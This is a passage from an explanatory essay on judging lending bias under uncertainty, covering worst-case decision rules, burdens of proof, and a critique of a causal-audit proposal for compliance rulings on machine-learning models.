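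Their objective includes losses and costs but no measure of group bias. In the lending example, the officer's 1,000 loans produce 100 defaults in either world. If a model that approves half of each group makes the 1,000 loans instead, they produce 200 defaults in World 1 and 100 in World 2. A rule that minimises worst-case defaults would therefore send every case to the officer, unless the officer's time cost more than the defaults it prevented. If World 2 is true, sending every case to the officer preserves all of the favouritism.

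The bank has to weigh two possible mistakes. If it replaces the officer and World 1 is true, 100 more loans will default, costing the bank $460,000 ($4,000 in losses and $600 in forgone profit per loan). If it keeps the officer and World 2 is true, group A will get 100 loans that would have gone to group B under equal treatment. The bank cannot determine from the records or a robust method how many unfair refusals would justify that expense.

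The bank can at least avoid committing to one mistake. For example, it could send a random tenth of applications to the model, which would approve about 100 loans. About 20 of those would default in World 1 and about 10 in World 2. Finding out which world the bank is in would cost about $46,000 in World 1 and nothing in World 2.

The bank could also have one employee collect the evidence, such as signed contracts, and another decide without knowing the applicant's group. This would keep the useful information in World 1 and prevent direct favouritism in World 2. It works only if the evidence does not reveal the group and the first employee looks equally hard for contracts in both groups.

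### Excuses and verdicts

A lender might welcome a report that its bias cannot be determined and do nothing further. It also has some control over the uncertainty, because it designs the forms and decides whether to keep records of phone calls. If uncertainty always worked in its favour, it would have a reason to record less.

The report should say what evidence would show whether there was bias, what that evidence would cost, and when the lender will collect it. A lender that attributes an approval gap to unrecorded reasons should have to name them and explain why they would be so much more common in one group. The conclusion "we cannot determine whether there was bias" supports neither an accusation of bias nor the claim "we found no bias". People can also object to the 20-point gap in approval rates itself, whatever caused it.

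Courts and regulators have to decide cases even when the evidence is incomplete. Rules on the burden of proof let them do so without pretending to know the answer, because the rules determine which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. The IntelliVision complaint worked similarly. The count about bias alleged that the company's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so a lack of evidence for those claims was enough to support the count.

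An expert witness should resist pressure to reduce a range to a single number so that the court can reach a verdict. The expert can say how different the groups would have to be for the disparity to have an innocent explanation, and the court can decide whether it believes they differ that much. Who should bear the burden of proof is a legal and political question. Placing the burden on lenders would encourage them to keep better records, but some who had treated everyone alike would lose their cases.

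### A proposal for compliance rulings

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose building sensitivity analysis into regulation. Before using a model, an institution publishes a causal diagram and marks each path from group to decision as allowed or forbidden. An auditor then estimates the "causal harm rate", the share of people who would receive a different decision if their group changed and the effect travelled only along forbidden paths. This rate may not exceed 5%. A signed record of each decision includes a digital fingerprint of the diagram, so the institution cannot later replace the diagram without detection.

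To test a ruling, the auditor adds a hidden yes-or-no confounder at strengths from 0 to 1.5 and re-estimates the harm rate at each strength. Kareem and Çeliktaş tried this on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, whose characteristics they matched to summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority. When they built in direct discrimination against women, the harm rate was 43%. Even with the strongest confounder, the lower end of the confidence interval was about 21%, so the ruling of non-compliance held.

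Publishing the diagram in advance would stop an institution from inventing an innocent explanation after an audit. But the result still depends on the diagram. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left out the direct arrow from gender to the outcome, the rate fell to 1.2% and the method missed the discrimination. A bank in the lending example could publish a diagram in which group affects approval only through the good sign, and mark that path as allowed. The bank would pass even if World 2 were true, because its records fit this diagram as well as one with a direct arrow.

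Kareem and Çeliktaş also do not justify stopping their experiments at a strength of 1.5 or compare that value with the strength of any recorded variable. They report a harm rate of 39% for a case in which gender discrimination supposedly works through age. This figure is hard to interpret because age does not depend on gender in their published equations, so changing an applicant's gender could not affect the decision through age.

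The sensitivity results cover only findings of harm. A finding of compliance needs the opposite check, that the upper end of the range stays below the limit for every plausible strength of the unrecorded variable. A regulator that adopted the proposal should therefore allow three rulings. The ruling should be "compliant" if the whole range is below the limit under every defensible diagram, "non-compliant" if the whole range is above the limit under every defensible diagram, and "undetermined" in all other cases, including the lending example. An undetermined ruling should set a deadline for collecting better evidence.
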